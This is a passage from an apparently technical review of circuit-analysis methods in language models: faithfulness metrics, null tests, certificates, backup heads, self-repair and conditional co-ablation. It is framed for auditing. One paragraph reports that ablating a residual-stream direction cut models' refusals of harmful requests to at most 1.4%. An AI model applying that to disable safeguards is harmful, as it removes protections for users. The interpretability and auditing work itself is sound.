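Miller and colleagues found that a circuit can match the model on average and still have extreme faithfulness scores on some prompts, with a few above 10,000%. Wu and colleagues attribute this mostly to division by a small number. Suppose that moving from the corrupted prompt to the clean one changes the model's output measure by 0.80 on prompt A and 0.01 on prompt B, and the circuit's by 0.50 and 0.21. Dividing the circuit's change by the model's gives a faithfulness of 0.63 on A and 21 on B, even though the circuit's change is closer to the model's on B (a difference of 0.20) than on A (0.30).

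Fixed-size circuits also cover less of the mechanism on prompts like B, where the behaviour is weak. On these prompts, the most important edges contribute much less than usual while the many minor edges contribute about the same, so the edges left out of the circuit make up a larger share of the total.

Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the totals, which gives 0.71 / 0.81 = 0.88 here, and describe the extreme scores as largely benign. That is reasonable for judging a circuit overall, but less reassuring when an audit focuses on prompts the model only just refuses, because a gap of 0.20 could reverse the answer. An auditor should report the raw gap on those prompts as well as the pooled score.

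### Many circuits that pass the same test

More data cannot identify the right circuit if several fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to check every circuit. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that got every answer right. They then looked for ways to label each remaining circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations.

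In this network, 85 circuits passed, with an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, which gives about 45,500 explanations of a function with four possible inputs. Starting from a proposed algorithm did not produce a unique explanation either. Two different XOR algorithms matched the network perfectly when the team intervened on its internal states, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

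Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them down to one.

These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. For one circuit in another XOR network, the paper lists 24 labellings, some of which differ only in whether the last neuron is assigned one gate or another that gives the same output for every combination of inputs the neuron receives. XOR is also an unusually weak test because it has only four cases. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, so a language model, which uses the same components for many tasks, may also have fewer alternative explanations.

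Larger networks can still have this problem. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so an auditor who has found one good circuit does not know how many others exist.

### Networks with nothing to explain

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They had made many statistical comparisons without correcting for how many they made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI, in which standard methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

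Its own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a model's activations. Probes on the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from them, probably because information about the words survives a pass through random layers. Training did make a clear difference in the final layers of another model, Pythia-160M, where probes predicted the location of a named place better than they did on random versions of the model.

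For circuits, the paper relies on other studies, including exhaustive searches of tiny random networks. Its proposed test applies to any method. Run the complete analysis on B random networks, count the number b that score at least as well as the real one, and calculate

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If the real network is no different from the random ones, p will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. The smallest possible p is 0.048 with 20 random networks and about 0.01 with 100.

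The same formula applies to matched random sets, and researchers often use too few of them. Xu compared each cluster of heads with five random sets, so p could not have been below 0.17. Zou and colleagues used ten, for a minimum of 0.09. The effects may still be real, but neither comparison could reach the usual 0.05 threshold by rank alone.

A set of heads that outperforms random sets matters more to the output than an arbitrary choice would. This test is easy to pass, because the search selects heads with large effects, and some heads will have larger effects than others even in an untrained network. Running the search on random networks instead shows how good a circuit it can find when training has not produced any mechanism.

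### A procedure for testing a circuit

An auditor can combine these checks as follows:

1. Divide the prompts before scoring anything. Hold some back for the final test, including whole templates.
2. Score every component on every remaining prompt and save the scores. Draw at least 100 bootstrap resamples, average the saved scores in each, and select a circuit each time. Methods that learn a mask need a new training run for each resample.
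3. Record the average overlap between these circuits and how often each component appears.
4. Fix the final circuit, then measure its faithfulness on the held-out prompts, overall and for each template. Bootstrap those prompts to get a range.
5. Score at least 100 matched random sets on the same held-out prompts and calculate p.
6. Repeat the search on copies of the model with random weights. If this takes too much compute, randomize one block of layers or shuffle the correct answers.
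7. Run a positive control, which is a case where the mechanism is already known, such as a transformer compiled from a program. If the method misses a known circuit, its failure to find one in the audited model means little.
8. Report the ranges and p-values, the settings, and any different circuits that did about as well.

With invented numbers, the results might read: "The 20-head circuit has a faithfulness of 0.80 on held-out prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.85. Two of 100 matched random sets scored as high (p = 0.03). Fourteen of the heads appeared in over 90% of resamples." A reader could use these results to decide which heads to take seriously.

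In their study of variance, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average bootstrap overlap exceeds 0.8. Their own bootstrap average was 0.561. The threshold can also be too strict, because overlap counts every edge equally. If two 100-edge circuits share the same 60 important edges, but each has 40 trivial edges that the other lacks, their overlap is only 0.43. Step 3 would reveal the 60 shared edges as the stable core.

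### Certifying that a few heads suffice

These checks estimate the uncertainty in a circuit, but an auditor may want to make a definite claim, such as that three heads are enough to carry an answer. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for such claims with a guaranteed limit on its error rate.

The test uses a base prompt and a donor prompt with different answers, such as the IOI pair ending "John gave a drink to" and "Mary gave a drink to". At the last token of the base prompt, it replaces the outputs of a set S of heads with their outputs on the donor prompt. The intervention succeeds if the model then prefers the donor's answer. Let μ_S be the success rate over all prompt pairs of this kind. "At most k heads suffice" at a threshold τ means that

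some set S of at most k heads has μ_S > τ

For GPT-2 small on IOI, the smallest such set at τ = 0.9 has three heads, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26. The two counts measure different things, because the three heads only have to carry the answer at the last token while the rest of the model runs normally.

To certify a claim, the auditor keeps a running score of the evidence. For a single candidate set with τ = 0.9, the score can compare a success rate of 0.95 with one of 0.9. It starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.95 / 0.9 ≈ 1.056, and each failure by 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. If the true success rate is 0.9 or less, the expected score never rises, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every query and assert the claim as soon as it reaches 20. This takes 56 successes if there are no failures, and each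 failure adds about 13 more.

The actual certificate compares several success rates at once and takes a weighted sum over the candidate sets. The sets are weighted 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, in the order a search proposes them. The weights never add up to more than 1, so the limit on errors holds however the search chose its candidates, as long as each set's evidence comes only from queries made after the search proposed it.

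For an error limit α, the average number of queries is at least ln(1/α) / D, where

D = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

and μ is the success rate of the best set. With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.9, the minimum is 42 queries if the best set succeeds 99% of the time, 179 if it succeeds 95% of the time, and about 5,200 if it succeeds 91% of the time. Clear cases need few queries, while a claim that is only just true can use up an audit's budget.

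He and colleagues tried this on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. They recorded each claim and the number of queries they expected it to need before testing it on new prompts. They certified 220 of 223 claims about heads, using between 32 and about 45,000 queries for each. Every certified set also passed on a separate sample. The certificates took 340,000 queries in total, far fewer than the 8 million interventions used to search for the heads and run a pilot study.

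Ordinary estimates are much less reliable near the threshold. In tests on ten training runs of Pythia-160M, He and colleagues collected 855 claims that were false for every set the search had proposed. The search's own estimates supported 151 of them, or 18%. Estimating every set's success rate from 100 sampled prompts supported a false claim in 12% of trials overall, but in 38% of trials where the best set fell short of the threshold by no more than two percentage points. The certificate supported a false claim in 0.1% of audits. The estimates go wrong because picking the best-scoring of many sets favors sets that scored well by chance.

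Showing that no smaller set of heads suffices takes far more queries than showing that a given set does, because the auditor must rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. He et al. established the exact minimum number of heads in six of 16 model-task combinations.

Three of those results concern factual recall. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all named countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, and needed exactly three, two and three heads respectively to carry the answer, so the number of heads does not simply grow with the model. The number can also change during training. In one Pythia run, accuracy on IOI stayed between 94% and 100% while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93% to 29%. A certificate for one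 version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next, even if both behave the same.

He et al. tested the claim that removing some direction in the residual stream would stop a model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. They certified it for five models, with 120 to 200 queries each. The models had refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests, but refused at most 1.4% with the direction removed. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. This is strong evidence that the directions control refusal, but it does not identify the heads that write or read them. The team counted a response as a refusal if a refusal phrase appeared in its first 12 tokens, so the result also does not show whether the models went on to give useful harmful answers.

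### What a certificate leaves unproved

An audit can certify that three heads suffice by finding just one set of three that works. Other sets of three may also work, and the certified heads may not be necessary, since the model might still answer correctly without them.

The word "suffice" can also mislead. A head can pass this test by only relaying an answer computed earlier, or by steering later heads towards that answer. In IOI, the heads that detect the repeated name act at an earlier token, so they could be essential to the computation and still never appear in a certified set. The test also does not show what role each head plays, so two different accounts of those roles could fit the same certificate.

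The guarantee covers the set of prompts from which the auditor sampled. When τ is 0.9, it still holds if the intervention fails on up to 10% of those prompts, and the failures could all come from one template. For the claims about heads, the guarantee covers only the model's preference between two answers, so the model might prefer the donor's answer to the original one and still write something else.

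## How backup components hide a component's importance

A model may keep giving the right answer after an analyst removes the heads that were producing it, because other heads can do the same job. Single ablation, the most common test of importance, therefore underrates any component that has a substitute, as well as the substitute itself.

### Two heads, either of which suffices

Imagine a model in which heads A and B can each supply a logit difference of 3, and running both adds nothing. Let a and b be 1 while a head is running and 0 once the analyst ablates it:

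m = 3(a + b − ab)

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |

The pairwise interaction is the damage from removing both heads minus the sum of the damages from removing each one alone, which here is 3 − 0 − 0 = 3. An interaction of zero means the damage from removing both equals that sum. A positive interaction means each head matters more once the other is gone, as with backups. If the model needed both heads, so that m = 3ab, removing either or both would cause damage of 3, and the interaction would be 3 − 3 − 3 = −3.

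Single ablation gives A and B a score of 0, the same as heads that do nothing, so an analyst who builds a circuit from the top of the ranking will leave out both. Gradients have the same problem, because the slope of m with respect to a is 3(1 − b), which is 0 while B is running. Gong and colleagues use this formula to prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model, so no score built only from those three measurements can tell them apart.

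In their version, B writes nothing until A is removed, so direct logit attribution on the intact model would give A its full score of 3 and B a score of 0.

### The hand-off between name movers

In GPT-2 small, ablating the three name mover heads lowers the logit difference on the indirect object identification (IOI) task only from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after the ablation.

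| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The documented backups' contribution rises by 1.11 and that of the other 133 heads by 1.16, so the backups supply slightly less than half of the recovery. The other heads include the two negative name movers, which make the right name less likely in the intact model.

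Removing the three name movers together causes damage of 0.28, and removing the eight backups together causes 0.30. Removing all eleven causes 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects (0.67). Treating the two groups as two components gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Random sets of eleven heads had roughly additive effects. Even with all eleven removed, the model keeps a logit difference of 1.27, about half the original, so these cannot be the only heads that favour the right name.

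The team also ablated the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which shows that part of the repair comes from changes in the backups' outputs.

Some of the eight backup heads may be mislabelled. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of patching each head with and without the name movers. Without them, the effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. But the effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 changed by at most 0.02, so those three look more like minor name movers that are always active. The two studies' results don't contradict each other, because they used different replacement values and one measured direct contributions while the other measured total effects.

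### The size of the repair

*The Hydra Effect* tested for self-repair outside IOI, in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The study compared each layer's direct effect on the top answer's logit with the drop in that logit after resample ablation of the layer. In most layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because ablation also disrupts later layers.

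In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

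Removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead resample-ablated one head at a time in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. Their text came from The Pile, the collection used to train Pythia, with a million tokens for most models. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head was adding 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

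Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effects were largest. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. For one head in Pythia-410M with substantial direct effects, the damage from ablation had no clear relation to those effects. An auditor therefore cannot correct an ablation score by assuming that later components always restore a fixed share of a head's effect, such as 70%.

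### Later heads that respond to earlier ones

Some of the repair is the end of an opposing effect. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, on ordinary web text. The head works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love" again.
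2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

McDougall and colleagues removed everything one negative head does except lower the logits of earlier tokens that the model already predicts, and this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output. On IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Removing the name movers makes that prediction much weaker, so the two negative heads suppress it less. This change accounts for 39% of the self-repair that follows.

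Backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers copy it, but once the name movers are removed, the backups attend to it more and copy it themselves.

It is still unclear what the backups respond to. McDougall and colleagues tested the obvious candidate, the direction in the residual stream that raises the name's logit, which the name movers write along. When they removed that direction from the signal reaching the backups, most backups behaved much as before. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a related result for retrieval heads in Pythia-410M. Fully ablating these heads made the backups contribute more, but deleting the retrieval heads' outputs only from the backups' direct inputs did not, so the signal may reach the backups through other components. Copy-suppression heads did respond to the direct deletion.

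Rushing and Nanda suggest a more general explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an early component signals that a task is needed, the first capable head performs it, and that head's output marks the task as finished for later heads. If an analyst removes the first head, the signal remains and a later head performs the task. They found supporting evidence that the backups start moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have such substitutes, and they present the hypothesis as speculative.

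### Normalization and erasure

Repair can happen even when no later head or neuron changes its output. The final normalization layer divides the residual stream by a scale S that grows with the stream's length as a vector. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, so the new scale S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head with nothing after it but this layer, Rushing and Nanda derive

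Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head was adding 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The normalization scale shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, normalization made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. They also describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

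Normalization explains little of the backup response on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalization scales at their original values, 81% of the growth in the backup components' ablation effects remained.

MLP layers can also cause self-repair when ablating a head stops them from cancelling its output. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the logit falls by 0.3 and the measured self-repair is 0.7. The gradient of the head's total effect contains the same near-cancellation, which AtP* is designed to correct.

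In *The Hydra Effect*, this kind of repair became more important with depth. After ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from MLPs. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But which neurons matter changes with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was largest. An auditor who identifies the erasing neurons on one prompt therefore can't assume that the same neurons matter on another.

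### Rankings that redundancy puts in the wrong order

Patching in both directions can expose part of the problem. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show that the two results for any component differ by exactly one term:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction with the rest of the model

In the two-head example, noising A does no damage and denoising it restores the full 3, so the interaction is −3. The pairwise interaction was positive, but this one is negative because it subtracts what A adds when B is not running from what A adds when B is running.

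Restoring name mover 9.9 alone raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head does. Its interaction is −2.281, so corrupting it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The head therefore ranks first by restoration but twelfth by corruption. Four heads labelled as backups also drop, from between 4th and 12th to between 15th and 128th.

Denoising also misses some important heads. Ranking heads by denoising leaves eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads outside the top 26, because the later heads that use their signals are still in their corrupted state. Ranking by noising puts all nine in the top 26. An auditor who runs only one of the two tests will miss a predictable part of the circuit.

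The size of the interaction depends on the prompts as well as the model. Its upper limit is the product of three quantities: how far the patch moves the component, how far the change of prompt moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves between those states. In GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. Rankings that agree can still be incomplete. With swapped names, all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 in the noising ranking.

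Among 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, 99 showed no measurable interactions. These compiled models can serve as positive controls for a circuit search, but most cannot be used to test whether the search would find a backup.

Interactions between groups of heads can be large enough that ablating more heads does less damage. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, because those heads then pushed the output towards the wrong name.

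Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a redundancy problem in four-layer models trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye ranked 20 components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and again by the accuracy lost when each was ablated alone. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting. In the sorting models, heads in the second layer tended to have large gradients and small ablation effects, while heads in the last layer showed the opposite pattern.

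Ye concludes that gradients overrate "bloats", the components with large gradients and small ablation effects. But removing a sorting model's bloats together lowered accuracy by an average of 43.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for removing one, which suggests that single ablation had underrated them. On sorting, removing the two most extreme bloats also lowered accuracy more (25.4 points) than removing the two most extreme "heroes" (13.9 points), which have small gradients and large ablation effects. Gradients were therefore arguably a better guide than single ablation to what the model needed.

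Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure divides the joint loss by the average loss for one component. Ye's counts imply about 3.5 bloated heads per model, whose separate losses would add up to roughly 11 points. Dividing by that sum gives a fairer ratio of about four. Ye also measured gradients with respect to weights, so the study does not directly test attribution patching, which uses gradients with respect to activations.

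### Mechanism or artefact

If a head contributes only after an analyst has ablated another component, perhaps an explanation of the model should not mention it. Rushing and Nanda point out that ablation can put a model in unnatural states that training never prepared it for. They first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but the normalization result showed that some of it was a side effect of arithmetic. Other cases of self-repair may also be side effects. *The Hydra Effect* adds that using parameters to protect against damage that never occurs in use seems wasteful. It conjectures that training occasionally breaks components, which would make backups useful during training, but the study did not test this.

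However, much of what researchers call repair reflects something the intact model was already doing. Copy suppression affects ordinary text, where removing head 10.7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the apparent repair on IOI comes from "counterweights", heads that oppose the answer even before ablation. Backup heads have ordinary uses too, since Rushing and Nanda saw them moving names in other text. They also respond when the name movers are only partly suppressed. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs by a quarter, the backups' outputs grew by about 4%, compared with 15% when the name movers were removed completely.

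Models do encounter some kinds of damage in use, such as corrupted input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained a ten-layer transformer only on clean number sequences. It still predicted the next number correctly about half the time when 40% of the input positions were corrupted. They consider this related to self-repair but distinct from it, and they did not show that the same components are responsible for both.

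An explanation of the intact model should include suppression and erasure, because they change its output on ordinary prompts. The normalization effect mostly concerns the measurement. An explanation of how the model answered a particular prompt can omit a dormant backup, but any prediction of what the model will do after the primary heads are removed must include it.

Suppose an auditor finds three attention heads that write most of a refusal. Those heads may have produced the refusal even if disabling them would not stop it, because backup components could take over. To test whether the heads produced it, the auditor should compare their direct effects with the effects of ablating them, and patch in both directions. A large direct effect with a small ablation effect suggests repair. Repeating the ablation with the normalization scales fixed shows how much of the gap comes from rescaling.

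Testing the second claim requires disabling the heads together and measuring the refusals themselves. If the developer plans to release the model with those heads disabled, the objection that ablation creates an unrealistic state does not apply, because users will interact with the model in that state.

Rushing and Nanda think partial repair is a limited threat to circuit searches, since a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after losing much of their measured effect. They also warn that repair can be complete on narrow tasks, which auditors often use. On IOI, a search that removes heads one at a time could easily miss the name movers. Testing every combination of heads is impossible in a large model, so methods such as conditional co-ablation start from a known set of heads and look for components that become important when that set is removed.

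## Finding the backup components

Conditional co-ablation (CoAx), which Gong and colleagues published in July 2026, ranks components by how much more they matter to a behaviour once an auditor has removed the heads that normally produce it. It works well on the one circuit with labelled backups, but the evidence from other circuits is much weaker.

### How conditional co-ablation works

The auditor starts with a primary set S, the components already believed to be responsible. For the IOI task, these are the three name movers.

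1. Run the intact model and save its logits, z₀.
2. Ablate each remaining component u on its own and record the change in the logits, δ(u) = z₀ − z(u).
3. Ablate all of S together and save the new logits, z(S).
4. Ablate S and u together and record the further change, δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S and u).
5. Rank the components by how much their effect grew:

score(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u))

E measures the size of a change across the whole vocabulary:

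E(δ) = average over prompts of Σ_t p_t (δ_t − δ̄)²

Here p_t is the intact model's probability for token t, and δ̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting δ̄ removes any shift shared by all tokens, which would not affect the output. The auditor does not have to specify a right answer, which helps with behaviours that have no obvious pair of answers to compare.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If ablating a head changes the logit difference by d, then E = 0.8 × 0.2 × d² = 0.16d². The table gives invented contributions for four heads.

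| Head | Contribution to logit difference, S present | Contribution, S removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60 |
| Always active | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.64 − 0.64 = 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppressor | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.01 − 0.16 = −0.15 |

Measuring effects only after removing S would put the backup level with the head that is always active. Subtracting the intact effect separates them.

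For each prompt, CoAx needs two runs per candidate plus two runs shared by all candidates, which makes 284 runs for the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues measured a total runtime of 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B, using 48 prompts on a single GPU.

### Why the intact model is not enough

Gong and colleagues used the example of heads A and B to prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model. CoAx distinguishes them by taking its second measurement after removing S, when ablating the backup damages the behaviour but ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

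Their other proof concerns what the change in effect contains. With two primary heads s and t,

δ(u | s, t) = δ(u) + I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t)

where I(u, s) is the pairwise interaction and I(u, s, t) is the part of the joint effect that single effects and pairs leave unexplained. For larger sets, the sum includes every interaction between u and any members of S.

The three-way term can be the only nonzero one. If any one of s, t and u is enough to produce a logit difference of 3, removing one or two of them changes nothing, so all the single effects and pairwise interactions are zero. Removing all three lowers the logit difference by 3, so I(u, s, t) = 3. A search over pairs would find nothing, but CoAx would find u if the auditor put both s and t in S.

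In the same example, if S contains only s, then t and u both score zero because each compensates when the other is removed. CoAx can miss two equally good backups in this way because it includes interactions with the primary set but not interactions among the candidates. Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel in the sum.

### Recovering the labelled backups

On IOI, Gong and colleagues measured how well each ranking picked out the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues had documented. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

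| Ranking | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| AtP*'s layer-blocking method | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of ablation effect | S removed | 0.758 |
| CoAx | Both | 0.941 |
| Growth in layer-blocking score | Both | 0.938 |
| Change in direct logit attribution | Both | 0.971 |
| Ratio of the two ablation effects | Both | 0.984 |
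| Activity correlated with the name movers' | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since gradients do nearly as well as CoAx when they also compare the states. The last two rows show that the intact model contains evidence about these backups. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only three kinds of measurement and a perfectly dormant backup. But ranking heads by their attention to the right name requires knowing what the backups do, which an auditor would rarely know in advance.

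Despite an AUC of 0.941, CoAx ranks only four of the eight backups among its first eight heads and about six among its first twenty. Ranking by the ratio puts all eight in the first twenty. Gong and colleagues prefer the difference because their second proof applies to it and because a ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

The labels came from experiments that removed the name movers, so they could favour any method that also removes them. As a check, the team compiled a second list from the intact model, consisting of heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. Three of the five heads on this list were documented backups. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list, and single ablation scored 0.444.

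The result depends on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random sets of three, the team selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Using each of these as the primary set gave an average AUC of about 0.40. Adding one unrelated head to the true set lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Leaving out name movers did no harm, as using only the strongest one gave 0.94. An auditor who is unsure whether a head belongs in S should therefore leave it out.

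### Whether the selected heads do the repair

Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held CoAx's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets of eight. However, a large drop in this test does not show that the heads are backups. The top eight heads from AtP*'s layer-blocking method produced a drop of 1.36, although none of them is a documented backup.

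CoAx's selection also made the circuit more complete. When the team removed the name movers, the responses of the full model and a circuit without backups differed by 0.47. Adding CoAx's top eight heads reduced this gap to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. Choosing heads by their ablation effect after removing S reduced the gap to 0.18, even though that ranking is much worse at finding the labelled backups.

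To distinguish the two selections, the team removed each one along with the name movers and compared the result with removing the documented backups. The logit differences were off by an average of 0.99 for CoAx, 1.71 for the simpler score and 1.24 for random sets. CoAx's error is large relative to the intact logit difference of 2.57, though Gong and colleagues call the match close. CoAx's advantage over random sets was clearer across the full output distribution, where its KL divergence was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random sets.

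### Evidence from other circuits

Labelled backups exist only for IOI in GPT-2 small. For other cases, the team measured repair directly, as the extra loss from holding one head at its intact output after removing a primary set. Their twelve tests covered four types of head, with three prompt forms for each. CoAx's ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of the tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123, with a 95% interval of 0.047 to 0.201. It was only 0.204 even for the name movers. The ranking therefore carries some information about repair, but too little for choosing individual heads.

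Part of the disagreement may come from heads like the suppressor in the invented example. After S is removed, the suppressor lowers the logit difference by 0.2 instead of 1.0, which repairs 0.8 of the damage. Its ablation effect has shrunk, so CoAx gives it a negative score. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small behave this way.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* suggests that such components are common. Its experiments used four models of seven to nine billion parameters that judged statements true or false, with one or two neurons carrying just over half of each model's verdict. The experimenters varied those neurons' signal λ from its normal value (1) to that of the opposite verdict (−1). They fitted each later component's contribution to the verdict with a straight line:

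contribution = own + γλ

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. For 52 of those 68, the slope was negative, meaning the component's support for the verdict grew as the signal weakened. The researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion may not hold for other components.

The strength of the response was partly predictable without running the model. In each model, the size of γ had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with how closely a component's input weights matched what the main neurons write. An auditor could use this match to shortlist components to test, but it does not predict whether a component opposes the main neurons or passes on their signal.

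Gong and colleagues also tried CoAx on eight other models, using the four strongest induction heads as the primary set. In every model, removing ten more heads chosen by CoAx did more damage than removing ten random ones, 6.7 times as much on average. AtP*'s layer-blocking method averaged 6.9 times without using the primary set in its scores. Any head that matters to the behaviour does well in this test, whether or not it is a backup, so the results are only weak evidence that CoAx can find backups in larger models.

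### AND, OR and ADDER structures

CoAx needs a primary set, and identifying one is a separate problem. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, 2025) search for redundancy without a primary set by combining noising and denoising. They classify the connections from several "senders" into one "receiver" as follows.

| Structure | When the receiver works | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
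|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Only when every sender is active | Every sender | At most one |
| OR | When at least one sender is active | At most one | Every sender |
| ADDER | In proportion to the number of active senders | Every sender | Every sender |

When two senders form an OR structure, a greedy search such as ACDC discards the one it tests first and keeps the other. A gradient-based search does not test removals in sequence, so it finds neither.

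Running both searches separates the structures. Edges found only by noising belong to AND structures, edges found only by denoising belong to OR structures, and edges found by both belong to ADDER structures. This works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges.

In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues compared the combined search with noising alone on IOI, the later-year task and a grammatical agreement task. With the same number of edges, the circuits from the two methods were about equally faithful, but removing the combined search's circuit damaged performance more. The combined search was also more consistent across random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, it reduced the average number of edges on which two runs disagreed by about 22 for ACDC and 90 for edge pruning. The OR structures in the IOI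 circuit almost always joined heads with the same role, as backups would.

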